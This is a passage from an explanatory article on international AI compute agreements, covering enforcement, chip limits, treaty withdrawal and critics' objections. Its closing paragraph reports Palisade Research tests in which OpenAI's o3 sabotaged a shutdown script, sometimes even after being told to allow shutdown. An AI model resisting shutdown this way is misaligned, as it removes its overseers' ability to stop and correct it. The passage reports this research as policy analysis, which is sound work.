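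The decision to act is the greater problem. Nuclear deterrence works because a country that fires first expects the other to fire back. Under this agreement, the enforcing country has to fire first, so fear of retaliation would discourage enforcement. If the United States cheated, China could punish it only by accepting the loss of its own new data centres, factories and robots, which by then could be most of its physical economy. China would also fall further behind. In the plan's forecast for 2040, the United States has 35 per cent of the world's compute and China has 20 per cent, a ratio of less than two to one. With only the reserves left, the ratio would be ten to one. Beijing therefore has a reason to suspect that Washington might provoke mutual destruction to widen its lead.

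One proposed fix is to let reliable AI systems destroy the data centres automatically when they detect a violation. This would make the threat more believable, but a false alarm could be ruinous. If 200 sites were each checked once a day, with a one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm per check, the chance of at least one mistaken attack would be 7 per cent each year and about 50 per cent over ten years. No monitoring method tested so far has an error rate close to one in a million.

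Friedman objects that the plan ignores the interests of Canada and Mongolia. Each would host a foreign power's most valuable military target. They could demand money or security guarantees, and a later government could order the data centres to close. Adding more AI powers would complicate the plan further. If Europe split its data centres between places within American reach and places within Chinese reach, neither power could destroy all of Europe's compute without the other's help.

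### Limiting chips instead

The simplest way to prevent a surge is to build fewer chips. Forethought tentatively favours starting with a ban on new data centres and chip factories and letting AI improve slowly through better software. A state that broke such an agreement would have much less spare compute, so its rivals would have more time to notice and respond without having to destroy much of the world economy.

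Forethought admits this has drawbacks for safety. Developers without enough compute for large models that write out their reasoning in readable words may turn to more efficient models that reason in internal codes nobody can follow. Software also leaks to secret projects more easily than hardware does, although better security and methods that work only at large scale would help.

Its best argument is that starting with few chips keeps more options open. If governments find software progress too dangerous, they can build more data centres later, though this takes time. But once they have built thousands, they would have to persuade the owners to dismantle them if the agreement turned out to be unenforceable.

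The book draft also has a version of the surge problem, because it limits training and tracks new chips but does not cap how many chips members may own. It protects against a surge mainly through the conditions it places on leaving.

### Leaving a treaty

A member can withdraw from the book draft's treaty with 12 months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests. During that year, it must send its larger clusters and its chipmaking equipment to places under the agency's control or make them permanently unusable. After leaving, it would still face Protective Actions if it tried to build a superintelligence.

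The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty allowed withdrawal for almost the same reason but required much less of a state that left. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to give up all their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and they had destroyed nearly 2,700 by 1991. Either could leave by giving six months' notice and stating its reasons, without having to give up any factories, designs or engineers.

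In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a cruise missile that the treaty banned. Russia denied it, and years of talks failed to settle the matter. The United States gave notice in February 2019 and left the treaty on 2 August. Sixteen days later, it tested a ground-launched cruise missile of the kind the treaty had banned. Russia said it would not deploy such missiles unless the United States did, then dropped this restraint in August 2025.

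The INF withdrawal shows how quickly a prepared state can resume a banned activity if it has kept the necessary industry. The danger would be greater for AI because the chips would already exist. Over 12 months, 100,000 H100-equivalents running at 40 per cent of full speed could perform 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, more than 1,000 times the draft's limit on a training run. The removal rule therefore makes sense, but the draft sets no interim deadlines within the year. Requiring the largest clusters to be removed first, within weeks, would be safer.

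A state that left to build a forbidden model would have little reason to follow these steps, because they would take away the equipment it needed. It could expel the inspectors and keep the chips. North Korea did something similar with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which requires three months' notice of withdrawal. North Korea gave notice in 1993, then suspended its withdrawal one day before it was due to take effect. In January 2003, soon after expelling inspectors, it announced that it needed to wait only the remaining day. It tested its first nuclear bomb in 2006.

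To guard against this, members could place some chips in other countries when they joined, or rely on a kill switch like the one in Plan A. But conditions that make leaving almost impossible also make joining less attractive. China would be agreeing to dismantle its most advanced chip factories if it ever left, after spending years and enormous sums to stop depending on foreign ones.

### The case against AI arms control

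Michaela Dodge and Michael Hochberg think the United States should not seek such an agreement. Dodge is a scholar at the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank, and Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies. They argue that arms control can count and limit weapons, but AI is a general-purpose technology. The same model can write a legal brief or a phishing campaign, and inspectors would see no change in the equipment.

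They also expect any agreement to bind American companies more than Chinese ones. American companies would mostly obey a treaty because courts would enforce it, but the Chinese Communist Party could let Chinese companies ignore it. They compare this with Germany's violations of the Versailles Treaty and the Soviet Union's record on arms control. China is behind in AI models and chips, so it would catch up more easily if others slowed down while it tried to speed up. They instead favor denying China and its allies chips, cloud access, software and expertise as broadly as possible, while American companies advance as fast as they can.

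Their objection to verification is strong against rules about purpose but weaker against limits on large training runs, which leave more evidence. According to 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo says that about 99 per cent of AI compute sits in large data centres that states could declare, and that monitoring equipment would add perhaps 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of a new data centre. He is promoting his own plan, and inspectors still lack reliable methods, so it would be fair to say that states cannot verify such limits yet, though calling verification impossible goes too far.

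Dodge and Hochberg's alternative also has an enforcement problem. They point out that Singapore has charged three men with fraud over servers containing restricted Nvidia chips, and that a Reuters review found at least 11 Chinese organisations seeking banned chips through cloud services. They want export controls to cover even chips already sold. Enforcing those controls would require much of the information that a treaty's inspectors would need about who has which chips, but the enforcers would not have China's permission to look for it.

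The evidence is mixed on whether a slowdown would favour China. The AI Futures Project argues that Chinese companies that learn from American models would slow down too, and Dodge and Hochberg themselves say that DeepSeek almost certainly trained on the outputs of Western models. But Forethought shares some of Dodge and Hochberg's concern about Plan A. Publishing all research and letting China build nearly as many chips as the United States would leave China in a much stronger position if the deal collapsed and nobody destroyed the new data centres. A treaty that kept research secret and let neither side add chips would not have this drawback.

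The INF Treaty partly supports the claim that a treaty binds the honest side while the other side cheats. The United States kept to the treaty for five years after publicly accusing Russia of breaking it, and five years would be far too long in AI. But the United States did eventually withdraw, so a treaty need not bind the honest side forever. A compute agreement could shorten the wait by letting a state suspend its own limits within days of a confirmed violation, though this would start the race the agreement was meant to prevent.

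The deepest disagreement is over whether winning the race would make the United States safe. Dodge and Hochberg describe tests by Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour. In 79 of 100 runs, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a script that was supposed to shut it down. When the researchers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, it still sabotaged the script in seven runs. Dodge and Hochberg conclude that limiting the spread of such systems is very important. But denying chips to China would not make an American model easier to shut down, and developing models as fast as possible would leave less time to solve that problem.
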